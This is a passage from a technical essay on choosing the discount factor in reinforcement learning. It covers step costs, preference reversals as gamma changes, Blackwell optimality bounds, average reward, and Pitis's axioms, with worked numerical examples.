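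Even when a goal reward and step costs lead to the same best policy, one may be easier to learn from. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) recounts a 1993 result by Koenig and Simmons about Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates action values from experience. If all estimates start at 0, the time needed to learn from a goal reward can grow exponentially with the number of states. With step costs, it grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Step costs make tried actions look worse than untried ones, so the agent explores. A goal reward provides no such guidance until the agent first finds the goal.

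In one of that paper's environments, with γ = 0.95, the gap between the values of competing actions was about 0.0024 with the goal reward and 0.0485 with step costs. The second gap is about 20 times the first, as the formula predicts, because 1/(1 − γ) is 20 at γ = 0.95. With a larger gap, an estimation error is less likely to reverse the agent's choice.

### Speed against certainty

Discounting also affects how much risk an agent accepts to arrive sooner. Suppose a robot can take a safe route of 20 steps or a shortcut of five steps with a 10% chance of falling down a staircase and never arriving. At γ = 0.99, the safe route is worth 0.99²⁰, or 0.818 of the goal reward, and the shortcut is worth 0.9 × 0.99⁵, or 0.856. The robot takes the shortcut even though its effective horizon of 100 steps is five times the length of the safe route. It chooses the safe route only if γ is above 0.9^(1/15),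 or about 0.993.

Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, study traps of this kind. They show that undiscounted step costs guarantee a plan that reaches the goal with certainty, if such a plan exists, but that discounted step costs and discounted goal rewards do not.

Their explanation is that discounting makes an agent optimistic about uncertain outcomes, because γ^τ is a convex function of the arrival time τ, so arriving early adds more value than an equally large delay takes away. At γ = 0.9, arriving after exactly ten steps is worth 0.349. An even chance of arriving after one step or 19 steps has the same average arrival time but is worth 0.518.

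*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, when γ is close enough to 1, the best policy maximizes the probability of success and, among the policies that do so, minimizes the average length of successful runs. The proof applies to tasks with a limited number of steps and a reward only for success at the end. This result is one reason to use discounting to get shorter answers from language models.

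As with the printer loop, the shortcut is the right choice if γ stands for a real risk, here a 1% chance of breaking down at each step. If γ was chosen only for mathematical convenience, the robot is taking a risk that nobody intended.

ICLR Blogposts' *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals* applies undiscounted step costs only to policies that eventually reach the goal, which keeps the total cost finite. But if every route has some chance of ending in a trap where the costs continue forever, every policy has an infinite expected cost, and the objective can't rank them. The designer then needs discounting, a finite penalty for failure, or an objective that puts the probability of success first.

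### Adding a constant to every reward

As in Exercise 3.22, adding a constant β to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a task that never ends. In a task that ends after T rewards, the addition is worth:

β(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = β(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

At γ = 1, this is βT. The amount depends on how long the task lasts, so a positive constant gives the agent a reason to prolong the task, and a negative one a reason to finish early. If every available policy takes the same number of steps, the constant again makes no difference.

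Adding 1 to every reward, including the 0 for leaving, changes the agent's choice for some discount factors. Leaving then gives 1, while going on gives five rewards of 0 followed by 11. The discount factor above which the agent goes on falls from 0.806 to (1/11)^(1/5), or about 0.619. An agent with γ = 0.7 therefore goes on instead of leaving.

Adding a constant to every reward can make a far-sighted agent do worse than a short-sighted one. Suppose an agent next to a goal can collect 10 and finish, or wander for 0 per step. If every reward increases by 0.1, finishing now gives 10.1, and wandering forever is worth 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.9 but 100 at γ = 0.999. The agent with γ = 0.9 therefore finishes, while the one with γ = 0.999 wanders forever. In this example, the agent never finishes if γ is above about 0.990.

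*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate experts, includes a three-state version of the problem. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter the third, which ends the episode. All rewards are +1 in one version and −1 in the other, so the sign alone determines whether the agent should stop early.

This can distort imitation learning, where a program infers a reward function from an expert's behavior. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes a "survival bias" that arises when the inferred rewards are always positive and a "termination bias" that arises when they are always negative. Both occur because the end state implicitly has a reward of 0. An agent may appear to have learned the task when it has only learned to stay alive or to stop quickly.

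Rewards inferred from human preferences can have a similar flaw. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a case in which adding a constant to the learned function doesn't change how well it fits the preference data. The data therefore can't show which constant to use, although the choice can determine whether ending the episode is desirable. The paper sets the zero point by treating the end as a state that the agent never leaves, with a reward of 0 on every further step, and including those steps when learning the rewards.

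For rewards written by hand, the same device keeps an added constant β from changing the agent's preferences, provided γ is below 1 and the designer also adds β in the end state. In the example of leaving or paying, where β is 1, both options then gain exactly 1/(1 − γ), and the switch point returns to 0.806. A designer who prefers to end the episode can instead give the remaining constants as a single reward of β/(1 − γ), one step after the last ordinary reward.

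## What happens as the discount factor approaches one

A larger discount factor γ does not always make the agent more patient. In most of the examples so far, raising γ changes the agent's preference once, towards the plan whose rewards come later, but this pattern can fail in an environment with only three nonzero rewards. Every finite problem has a γ beyond which the best policy stops changing, but that γ can be extremely close to 1.

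### A fork where the preference changes twice

In Samiei and colleagues' hazard fork, the left branch gives an immediate reward of 10. The right branch gives 0, then 50, then −50, so its value is 50γ − 50γ².

| γ | Left branch | Right branch | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 8.0 | left |
| 0.3 | 10 | 10.5 | right |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | right |
| 0.7 | 10 | 10.5 | right |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8.0 | left |
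| 1 | 10 | 0 | left |

The branches are equally good when γ² − γ + 0.2 = 0, which gives γ = (1 ± √0.2)/2, or about 0.276 and 0.724. The agent goes right when γ is between these two values and left when γ is outside them.

Raising γ gives more weight to both the gain and the loss, but at different rates. At γ = 0.2, the gain of 50 counts as 10 and the loss as 2. At γ = 0.5 they count as 25 and 12.5, and at γ = 0.9 as 45 and 40.5. In the middle range, the gain already counts for a good deal, while the loss still counts for much less because it comes one step later.

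The agent earns a lower undiscounted total at γ = 0.5 than at γ = 0.2, because it passes up the 10, collects 50 and then loses 50. A designer who tests only γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8 sees the agent go left both times and could easily assume it also goes left in between.

Two agents can make the same choice here for different reasons. The agent with γ = 0.1 goes left because it heavily discounts everything on the right branch, while the agent with γ = 0.9 goes left because of the loss. If the designer removed the loss, the right branch would be worth 5 to the first agent and 45 to the second, and only the second would switch to the right branch.

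### When there can be only one switch point

Suppose two plans have fixed reward sequences. Subtracting one sequence from the other leaves a difference dₜ at each step, and the difference in value is:

D(γ) = d₀ + d₁γ + d₂γ² + …

A switch point is a γ between 0 and 1 at which D(γ) changes sign. Descartes' rule of signs limits the number of switch points. A polynomial has at most as many positive roots as its coefficients have sign changes, and any shortfall is even.

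For a choice between r now and R later, the differences are −r and +R. They change sign once, so there is exactly one positive root, and it lies below 1 if R is larger than r. In the hazard fork, the differences are −10, +50 and −50. They change sign twice, so there can be two switch points or none. If the gain and loss were 30 instead of 50, the right branch would never be worth more than 7.5, and the agent would go left at every γ.

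The rule is less useful for tasks that repeat. In Exercise 3.22, the differences are −1, +2, −1, +2 and so on, with infinitely many sign changes, although there is only one switch point. A running total of the differences gives a better limit. Dividing D(γ) by 1 − γ, which is positive, leaves its roots between 0 and 1 unchanged and turns the coefficients into running totals:

D(γ)/(1 − γ) = d₀ + (d₀ + d₁)γ + (d₀ + d₁ + d₂)γ² + …

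Descartes' rule also covers infinite sums of this kind, so the number of switch points is at most the number of times the lead in total undiscounted reward changes. In Exercise 3.22, the running totals of the difference in reward are −1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 3 and so on, so the lead changes once. The mail loop also overtakes the printer loop only once. In the hazard fork, the lead changes twice: left leads by 10, then right leads by 40, then left leads by 10 again.

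A larger γ means more patience when one plan falls behind at first, overtakes the other once, and then stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. In that case, the preference switches at exactly one value of γ, and the slower plan is better above it. If chance affects the outcome, the same test works with the expected reward at each step.

### Any number of reversals

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) proves that the preference can reverse any number of times. For any even number of chosen discount factors between 0 and 1, it constructs a two-action problem in which the best action changes at exactly those values. The problem needs only two more states than there are changes.

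The first action gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. The second leads through a chain of states with one reward each, so its value is a polynomial in γ whose coefficients are the rewards. A polynomial can always be found that passes through a given set of points, and Grand-Clément and Petrik choose one that equals 0.9 at γ = 0 and 1 at every intended switch point.

They illustrate this with switch points at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Solving for the rewards gives about 0.90, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60. The first action is better below 0.2, between 0.4 and 0.6, and above 0.8, while the second is better in the two remaining intervals.

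The theorem shows only what is possible. These rewards need fine tuning, and the second action is never better by more than about 0.004, so the choice matters little and a learning agent could hardly tell the two actions apart. The hazard fork is a more realistic warning because it needs only a gain followed by a loss, and at γ = 0.5 the right branch is worth 25% more than the left.

### Why the reversals come to an end

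In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the agent's preferences eventually stop reversing as the discount factor approaches 1. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that such a problem has at least one policy, now called Blackwell-optimal, that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. In the hazard fork, this policy goes left, as does the most short-sighted agent.

The proof, as Grand-Clément and Petrik present it, starts from the Bellman equation for a fixed policy. If V lists the values of all states, r their expected rewards and P the transition probabilities under the policy, then:

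V = r + γPV, or (I − γP)V = r

Here I is the identity matrix. This is a system of linear equations, and Cramer's rule gives each state's value as a ratio of two determinants. Both determinants are polynomials in γ, so each value is a rational function of γ.

The difference between two policies' values from the same state is then also a rational function, so unless it is zero everywhere, it can be zero at only finitely many discount factors. In Exercise 3.22, the value of "always left" minus that of "always right" is (1 − 2γ)/(1 − γ²), which is zero only at γ = 0.5.

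For any γ, some policy that chooses one fixed action in each state is optimal, so we only need to compare policies of this kind. With A actions in each of S states, there are A^S of them. Since there are finitely many pairs of policies, and the values of each pair cross at finitely many γ, there is a largest crossing below 1. Between that crossing and 1, the order of any two policies from any state stays the same, so a policy that is optimal at one γ in that range is optimal at all of them.

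Dewanto and Gallagher credit Richard Smallwood with showing in 1966 that the range of discount factors splits into finitely many intervals, with one policy optimal throughout each. The hazard fork has three such intervals. In the last interval of any finite problem, raising γ no longer makes the agent more patient, because its policy stays the same.

### The Blackwell discount factor

A designer who wants a Blackwell-optimal policy could solve the discounted problem at a γ in that last range. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that finding the start of the range takes some care. They use a problem with three actions:

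- a₁ gives 1 and ends the task, so it is worth 1.
- a₂ gives 0, 6 and −8, so it is worth 6γ − 8γ².
- a₃ gives 0, 8/3 and −16/9, so it is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

| γ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| 0.375 | 1 | 1.125 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −1.08 | 0.96 |

Action a₁ is best when γ is below 0.25, a₂ is best between 0.25 and 0.5, and a₁ is optimal again from 0.5 onwards. Action a₃ never does better than a₁, but ties with it at γ = 0.75. A program that solves the problem at that value may therefore return a₃, which is worse than a₁ at every larger γ.

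The Blackwell discount factor is the smallest discount factor above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. In this example it is 0.75, although the Blackwell-optimal action a₁ is optimal from 0.5 upward. Grand-Clément and Petrik write that earlier work, including that of Dewanto and Gallagher, often overlooked the difference between these two thresholds.

For an exact solver, the difference matters only at the isolated values of γ where such a tie occurs, but for an approximate solver it can matter at other values too. At γ = 0.7 and γ = 0.8, a₃ is worth about 0.996, so a solver that accepts an error of 0.01 may return a₃ at either setting.

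Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, calls a discount factor "myopic" if it lies below the point from which a Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. By this standard, quite large discount factors can be myopic. In Denis's example, an agent can stay where it is for a small reward ε per step, or walk H steps to a place that gives 1 per step. Staying is better if ε exceeds γ^H. With ε = 0.01 and H = 1,000, every γ below about 0.9954 is myopic.

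A suitable γ doesn't guarantee a good result either. At γ = 0.996, walking is worth about 4.5 and staying 2.5, while the largest possible return is 250. The gap between the two is less than 1% of that maximum, so a learning algorithm with a permitted error of 1% could still choose staying, which earns a hundredth of the available reward per step in the long run.

Denis also writes that the optimal policy at a myopic γ always falls short of a Blackwell-optimal one. The hazard fork is a counterexample. By this definition γ = 0.1 is myopic there, since left stays optimal only from 0.724, but the agent with γ = 0.1 goes left anyway. (Denis assumes that no reward is negative, but adding 50 to every reward, including those after the end, meets this condition without changing the choice.)

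### How close to 1 is close enough

Grand-Clément and Petrik derive a bound on the Blackwell discount factor that holds for every finite problem with rational rewards and probabilities. At a crossing between two policies, a certain polynomial in γ is zero, and the same polynomial is also zero at γ = 1. After scaling, its coefficients are whole numbers. Two different roots of such a polynomial can't be arbitrarily close together, so the last crossing has to keep a minimum distance from 1. The distance is more than:

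1/(2 N^(N/2+2) (L + 1)^N), with N = 2S − 1 and L = 2S · r_max · m^(2S) · 4^S

Here S is the number of states, m is a common denominator of the rewards and probabilities, and r_max is the largest absolute value of the numerators when the rewards are written as fractions over m.

Exercise 3.22 has three states, whole-number rewards up to 2 and no randomness, so S = 3, r_max = 2 and m = 1. This gives N = 5 and L = 768, and the bound requires γ to be within about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ of 1. The actual switch point is γ = 0.5. Double-precision arithmetic can't represent a γ that close to 1, because its largest value below 1 is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ away from 1.

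The bound is still useful in theory because the number of digits needed to write the required γ grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Linear programming can therefore find a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time, with no assumptions about how the states connect. Value iteration would be impractical because its guaranteed progress per pass shrinks as γ approaches 1.

Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz (2025) later lowered the bound considerably in *Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games*, using stronger results on the distance between roots. They show that the Blackwell discount factor for problems without randomness is at most 1 − 1/(24W · C(2n, n)), where n is the number of states, W is the largest reward in absolute value and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a.

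In October 2026, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, lowered it again. They compare only policies that differ in a single state, which halves the degree of the polynomials, and they work with the interest rate (1 − γ)/γ instead of γ. If the rewards are whole numbers and the probabilities have a common denominator M, any interest rate below the following value is enough:

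1/(4W · M^(n−1) · C(n + 1, ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋))

For Exercise 3.22 this is 1/48, so any γ above 48/49, or about 0.980, is high enough. The table lists the corresponding effective horizons and also includes the choice between the printer and mail loops, which involves 14 states and rewards up to 20.

| Source of the threshold | Exercise 3.22 | Printer and mail loops |
|---|---|---|
| Actual switch point | 2 steps | 5 steps |
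| Grand-Clément and Petrik | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ steps | about 10³²⁴ steps |
| Gaubert and colleagues | 960 steps | 1.9 × 10¹⁰ steps |
| Allamigeon and colleagues | 49 steps | about 515,000 steps |

Even the tightest of these bounds gives a horizon about 100,000 times longer than the two loops require. The bound depends only on the number of states and the size of the numbers involved, so it must hold for the worst problem of that size.

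Some small problems need an enormous horizon. Allamigeon and colleagues cite earlier examples by Boros and colleagues (2013) and by Mukherjee and Kalyanakrishnan (2025) in which the required horizon grows roughly as 2^(n/3) for n states. Their own example, which amounts to a coin game, raises this to 2^(n−1). The agent can decline to play and receive 0 forever, or lose 1 for each attempt to throw n − 1 heads in a row. Tails sends it back to the start, and success brings 1 per step forever.

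With ten states, the agent needs nine heads in a row. It loses reward on each attempt and needs 512 attempts on average, so playing is worthwhile only if its effective horizon is above about 521 steps. With 21 states, the required horizon is about a million steps. Every Blackwell-optimal policy plays the game, but an agent with 21 states and γ = 0.999 does not.

The coin game depends on chance. In the hardest known examples without randomness, the required horizon grows more slowly, at about e^(c(n log n)^(1/3)) for some positive constant c, which still outgrows every polynomial in n. Allamigeon and colleagues leave open how much harder the deterministic case can get.

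Naik and colleagues see two obstacles to relying on a γ near 1 in practice. The threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance, and most algorithms that learn discounted values become less stable as γ approaches 1. They recommend maximizing the average reward instead.

### Average reward and what it leaves out

A policy's average reward is its expected total reward over the first T steps divided by T, in the limit as T goes to infinity. In Exercise 3.22, "always left" has an average reward of 0.5 and "always right" has 1.

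Discounted values and average reward are closely related when γ is near 1. The value of a policy is then approximately:

V ≈ g/(1 − γ) + h

Here g is the average reward, and h, called the bias, is how much the policy gains or loses compared with earning g on every step from the start. In Exercise 3.22, "always right" is worth about 1/(1 − γ) − 0.5 and "always left" about 0.5/(1 − γ) + 0.25. At γ = 0.99, these approximations give 99.5 and 50.25, both within 0.01 of the exact values.

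As γ approaches 1, the first term grows without limit and outweighs the other terms, so every Blackwell-optimal policy also has the highest possible average reward. The converse doesn't hold, because average reward ignores anything the agent earns in a finite time. A policy that takes a million unnecessary steps before entering the best loop has the same average reward as one that enters it immediately.

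In a task that ends, average reward is no help at all. Once the rewards stop, every policy averages 0. This applies to the corridor with one prize, to both branches of the hazard fork and to all three actions in the example with a tie at 0.75. (Grand-Clément and Petrik describe a₃ as not average-optimal, but in their example it ties with the others at 0.)

Average reward can also fail to distinguish between policies in a task that never ends. In Schneckenreither and Moser's variant of Exercise 3.22, both actions yield an average reward of 1 per step, but left is better at every γ below 1 because it gives its reward of 2 one step earlier.

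In 1969, Arthur Veinott proposed breaking such ties by comparing policies first by average reward, then by bias, and then by further terms that matter less and less as γ approaches 1. Dewanto and Gallagher give an example in which two policies tie on average reward and on bias, with a total reward of 2 each, but differ in the next term, and one is better at every γ. With n states, the first n terms are always enough to identify the Blackwell-optimal policies. Gaubert and colleagues show that far fewer can be enough if there is no randomness and the rewards are not too large.

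When γ is very close to 1, rounding can bring back the same ties. In Schneckenreither and Moser's variant, "always left" is worth about 1 more than "always right" for every γ near 1, while both values grow like 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.999999, both are about a million, so an error of one part in a million is enough to hide the difference. Dewanto and Gallagher therefore advise choosing a γ that is high enough for Blackwell optimality but not too close to 1.

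### Whether discounting ranks policies at all

Naik and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to discounting in continuing tasks, which have no end and no resets. A discounted-optimal policy must be at least as good as every other policy in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can choose its action in each state separately. Large problems have too many states for this, so designers use function approximation, where one formula with a limited number of adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, covers all states. That formula may be unable to represent the policy that is best in every state.

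Suppose an agent alternates between states A and B whatever it does, and its formula can't tell them apart, so it has to take the same action in both. Action x gives 1 in A and 0 in B. Action y gives 0 in A and 1.1 in B. The ideal policy takes x in A and y in B, but the agent can't represent it. At γ = 0.9, the two deterministic policies that remain have these values:

| Policy | Value from A | Value from B | Average of the two | Average reward |
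|---|---|---|---|---|
| always x | 5.26 | 4.74 | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| always y | 5.21 | 5.79 | 5.5 | 0.55 |

"Always x" is better from state A and "always y" is better from state B, so neither is better in every state. Naik and colleagues conclude that the usual definition of a better policy gives only a partial order, so some pairs of policies cannot be ranked. There is usually no best policy among those the agent can represent.

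A natural repair is to average each policy's values over the states, weighted by how often the policy visits them. This ranks every pair of policies, but it also makes γ irrelevant. If d(s) is the long-run share of time spent in state s, and g is again the average reward, then:

Σ d(s) V(s) = g/(1 − γ)

In the example, 0.50/0.1 is 5.0 and 0.55/0.1 is 5.5. Naik and colleagues take the argument from Sutton and Barto's textbook. Over a long run, each reward counts in full towards the return from its own step, with weight γ towards the return from the step before, with weight γ² towards the one before that, and so on. Every reward therefore has the same total weight, 1/(1 − γ), so γ does not affect the comparison.

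In course slides from UT Austin, a student asks why this symmetry should matter only with function approximation. The equation also holds when each state has its own entry in a table, and there it can seem to contradict the existence of switch points. At γ = 0.4 in Exercise 3.22, "always left" has the higher value from every state. But when each policy's values are averaged over the states it visits, "always left" scores 0.83 and "always right" scores 1.67.

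The two comparisons differ because the averages are taken over different states. "Always right" spends half its time one step away from a reward of 2, which raises its average. This doesn't affect an agent that chooses the action with the higher discounted value in its current state, so that agent still goes left. As Naik and colleagues acknowledge, algorithms that choose actions this way, such as Q-learning, therefore still depend on γ even though the averaged objective doesn't.

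One reply is to rank policies by their discounted value from the starting state. If the agent above always starts in A, "always x" is better at γ = 0.9. Naik and colleagues reject this approach for continuing tasks because it gives too much weight to the beginning of a long run and to states the agent may never see again. This argument is persuasive for a controller that runs for years, but less so for a robot that returns to its starting position every few minutes, or when 1 − γ represents a real risk of stopping. In both cases, what happens soon after the start deserves the extra weight.

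Average reward has practical drawbacks. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that basic value iteration may fail to converge without discounting, and that discounting makes some estimates less noisy but adds some bias. Discounted methods also work however the states connect, while many average-reward methods assume, for example, that every policy eventually settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that checking this condition is NP-hard even if the designer knows the whole problem, so no efficient method for it is known. A small change in policy can also make the average reward jump, which makes gradual improvement harder.

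These replies defend discounting mostly as a tool, and Naik and colleagues already accept that an algorithm might use γ as a tuning parameter while it maximizes average reward. But their objection does hold against a designer who trains a neural network on a continuing task with γ = 0.99 and assumes that "the best policy at γ = 0.99" is well defined. It may not be, unless the designer also specifies how much each state counts.

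### A reward that grows while the agent waits

All the guarantees of Blackwell's theorem depend on the problem being finite. For example, if a reward again grows by a constant percentage while the agent waits, this time 5% per step, collecting it after k steps is worth (1.05γ)^k times the initial reward. The agent therefore collects immediately if γ is below 1/1.05 (about 0.952) and never collects if γ is above that.

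At γ = 0.96, for example, a plan to collect after 100 steps is worth 2.2 times the initial reward, and a plan to collect after 1,000 steps is worth nearly 2,900 times that reward. Waiting one more step improves any plan to collect, but waiting forever is worth nothing, so no policy is optimal and the more patient agent does worse by any measure.

Blackwell's theorem doesn't cover this case because the state has to include the current size of the reward, which can take infinitely many values. The agent also has infinitely many policies to choose from, one for each possible waiting time. The proof needs a finite number of policies to guarantee a largest discount factor below 1 at which two policies' values cross.

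The theorem can still fail when rewards are bounded. In Hutter's example, the reward for collecting at step k is (k − 1)/k, which is always below 1. Collecting at step k + 1 is better than collecting at step k when γ exceeds 1 − 1/k². This threshold is 0.75, 0.889 and 0.9375 for k = 2, 3 and 4, and it approaches 1 as k grows. Each γ below 1 therefore has an optimal waiting time, but that time grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so no single waiting time is optimal for every γ close to 1.

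Limiting how long the reward grows does restore it. If growth stops after 100 steps, the problem has finitely many states, and for every γ between 0.952 and 1 the agent waits exactly 100 steps and collects about 131 times the initial reward.

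## Choosing the discount factor as part of the objective

In Exercise 3.22, the same rewards make "left" the best action at γ = 0.4 and "right" the best action at γ = 0.6. A reward function therefore doesn't fully specify the objective until the designer also states how much a delay matters. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) treats γ as part of what the user wants, not as a property of the environment.

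One of their examples has gold nuggets of different sizes at different distances. Suppose a nugget worth 1 is two steps away, a nugget worth 5 is 20 steps away, and the agent can collect only one. It goes to the large one if γ is above (1/5)^(1/18), or about 0.914. A designer who sees the agent take the small nugget at γ = 0.9 could raise γ above 0.914 or raise the reward for the large nugget from 5 to 7. Either change makes the agent choose the large nugget, but the inflated reward would also make it choose that nugget over an equally distant one worth 6, which is a mistake at any γ.

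### Where a value could come from

A real interest rate can justify a discount factor if the rewards are money. At 5% a year, an agent that makes one investment decision a month should have γ ≈ 0.996. The same rate gives a robot that makes ten decisions a second a γ of about 1 − 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so interest can't justify training such a robot with γ = 0.99.

A real chance that the agent will stop working can justify a lower γ. For a robot that takes ten steps a second, γ = 0.99 amounts to assuming that it will break down after ten seconds on average, which might suit a video game character but not a warehouse robot. The designer also has to check that the environment doesn't already include the risk. If a simulated robot can fall down the stairs and end the run, lowering γ to allow for falls counts them twice.

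That leaves the designer's own wishes. These can be turned into a number by asking what delay is worth what gain. A designer who would just accept a one-minute delay for 10% more reward has a discount factor of 1/1.1 per minute, which is about 0.99984 per step at ten steps a second. (Designers often choose a lower γ because it makes learning easier, but that is a fact about the algorithm and gives no reason to care less about later rewards.)

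The calculation assumes that the designer would accept the same trade in every situation. It's not obvious that a reasonable person would.

### Which axioms lead to discounting

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks what form an objective must take if the preferences behind it are rational. The preferences are between "prospects", each a starting state and a policy to follow from there. Pitis assumes that these preferences don't depend on the time or on what happened earlier, and adds seven axioms.

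The first four come from standard decision theory and apply to lotteries, which give each prospect with some probability:

- Asymmetry: nobody prefers p to q and also q to p.
- Negative transitivity: if p is not better than q, and q is not better than r, then p is not better than r.
- Independence: mixing p and q with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves the preference between them unchanged.
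- Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture is worse.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the preferences rank all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function U. U is unique except that it can be multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant.

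The other three axioms concern plans. The fifth makes two policies equally good from a state if they lead to the same behavior there, even if they would act differently in situations that never arise. The sixth, dynamic consistency, requires the agent to rank its later plans the same way just before an action and just after it. The seventh, horizon continuity, requires that, as n grows, following a policy for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as never switching.

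Discounting follows mainly from dynamic consistency. Take a state s and an action a, and let Π be the policy that the agent follows afterwards. Before the action, the utility of the whole plan is U(s, aΠ). After it, the utility is the expected value of U(s′, Π) over the possible next states s′. The two have to rank every Π, and every lottery over policies, in the same order. Two utility functions that do so can differ only by a positive multiplier and a constant, so:

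U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) E[U(s′, Π)]

This looks like the Bellman equation, with the constant R(s, a) as the reward and the multiplier Γ(s, a) as the discount factor. But the argument applies to each state and action separately, so it doesn't show that the multipliers are equal. The seven axioms allow a constant γ but don't require one.

If the discount factor represents the probability of surviving each step, it should depend on the state when some places are more dangerous than others. Suppose a robot survives each step on open floor with probability 0.999 and each step along the edge of a staircase with probability 0.95. A 20-step route across the floor has a 98% chance of success, while a five-step shortcut with three steps along the edge has an 86% chance. If the only reward is at the goal, every constant γ strictly between 0 and 1 favors the shortcut because it is shorter.

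Γ can exceed 1 in some states, because the seventh axiom only requires discounting in the long run. In one of Pitis's examples, an agent tries to stay on a path where each step has a reward of 25 and a factor of 1.2, but half the time it slips onto another path with a utility of 80. The utility U of this plan satisfies U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80), which gives U = 182.5. It stays finite because the agent is certain to slip eventually.

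### What a constant factor can and can't represent

Pitis's main example is an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the high path 50. From the middle path, jumping down immediately has a utility of 80, and jumping after one more step has a utility of 70. From the high path, jumping down twice immediately has a utility of 70, and doing so after one more step has a utility of 60.

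With γ = 0.9, the reward for a step on the middle path must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, and the reward for a step on the high path must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Staying forever is then worth −20 on the middle path and −30 on the high path, which reverses the order the designer wanted. Changing γ doesn't fix this, because the two rewards always differ by 10(1 − γ). Staying on the middle path forever is therefore always worth 10 more than staying on the high path, although the designer wanted it to be worth 50 less.

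Discount factors that vary by path fit all the numbers. On the high path, a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5 give 25 + 0.5 × 70 = 60 for jumping after one step and 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50 for never jumping. On the middle path, a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875 give 70 for jumping after one step and 0 for never jumping.

The damage from using a constant γ is limited, though. Pitis proves that for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, exactly one reward function makes the optimal values equal to the true utilities:

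R(s, a) = U\*(s, a) − γ E[U\*(s′)]

Here U\* is the utility of acting optimally from then on. On the cliff, an agent trained on these rewards jumps down immediately, as it should. Only its ranking of worse plans is unreliable. That matters if the agent never finds the best policy, for example because its neural network can't represent it. An agent that never learned to jump would prefer the middle path to the high one.

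The formula also shows that the agent's preferences depend on the reward function and γ together, so a designer can build foresight into either one. At γ = 0, it gives R(s, a) = U\*(s, a), and an agent that counts only the next reward behaves perfectly because each reward already includes the value of everything that follows. But to write such rewards, the designer has to know U\*, which means having already solved the problem. If the designer instead attaches rewards to events, such as picking up a nugget, all the foresight has to come from γ.

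The case for the result depends on its axioms. Pitis defends only one of the standard axioms, asymmetry, and people often violate dynamic consistency. Using Γ in practice is also hard. Pitis concedes that there is no obvious way to ask people for preferences between abstract prospects, and that small errors have large effects. For example, raising a constant factor from 0.990 to 0.991 adds 11% to the value of a steady reward. One alternative in the paper is to state preferences between goals and train a separate policy for each goal, with its own rewards and, if needed, its own γ.

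### Showing the user what each value does

Vamplew and colleagues propose that users choose between behaviors instead of values of the discount factor, γ. Usually, the designer fixes γ before training, and the user can't see how that choice affected the result without training another agent. Their proposed algorithm learns the best policies for a range of discount factors at the same time and presents them to the user.

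Learning many policies needn't take many times as much training as learning one. For problems with several kinds of reward, one method trains a single network that takes the user's preference parameters as an extra input, so experience gathered under one setting also improves the policies for the others. The same could be done with γ, and the user could later switch policies without retraining.

The paper proposes the idea but doesn't test it, though the small examples suggest that it could work. A finite problem has finitely many switch points, so the user may have only a few behaviors to compare, such as the two in Exercise 3.22. But if the grid of discount factors is too coarse, it can miss a behavior that is best only in a middle range, as in the hazard fork.

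A discount factor chosen in one environment may also not suit another. A user who watches an agent with γ = 0.95 walk 20 steps to the large nugget may be happy with it. If the large nugget is 200 steps away, the same agent takes the small one, because the switch point has risen to about 0.992. So the user should see the policies in environments with delays as long as those the agent will face in use.

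### Seconds instead of steps

Lee (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that γ is part of the objective, not the physical sampling interval. The two are easy to confuse because γ applies once per step. At γ = 0.99, the discount's half-life is 69 steps, which is 6.9 seconds for a robot that makes 10 decisions a second and 1.4 seconds for one that makes 50. Lee gives 10 to 50 per second as an example of the rates at which learned policies run. An engineer who raises the rate from 10 to 50 without changing γ makes the robot discount future rewards five times as fast in real time.

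To keep the preference unchanged, the designer has to raise γ to the power of the step length. If γ is the discount factor per second and each step lasts δ seconds, the factor per step is:

γ_δ = γ^δ

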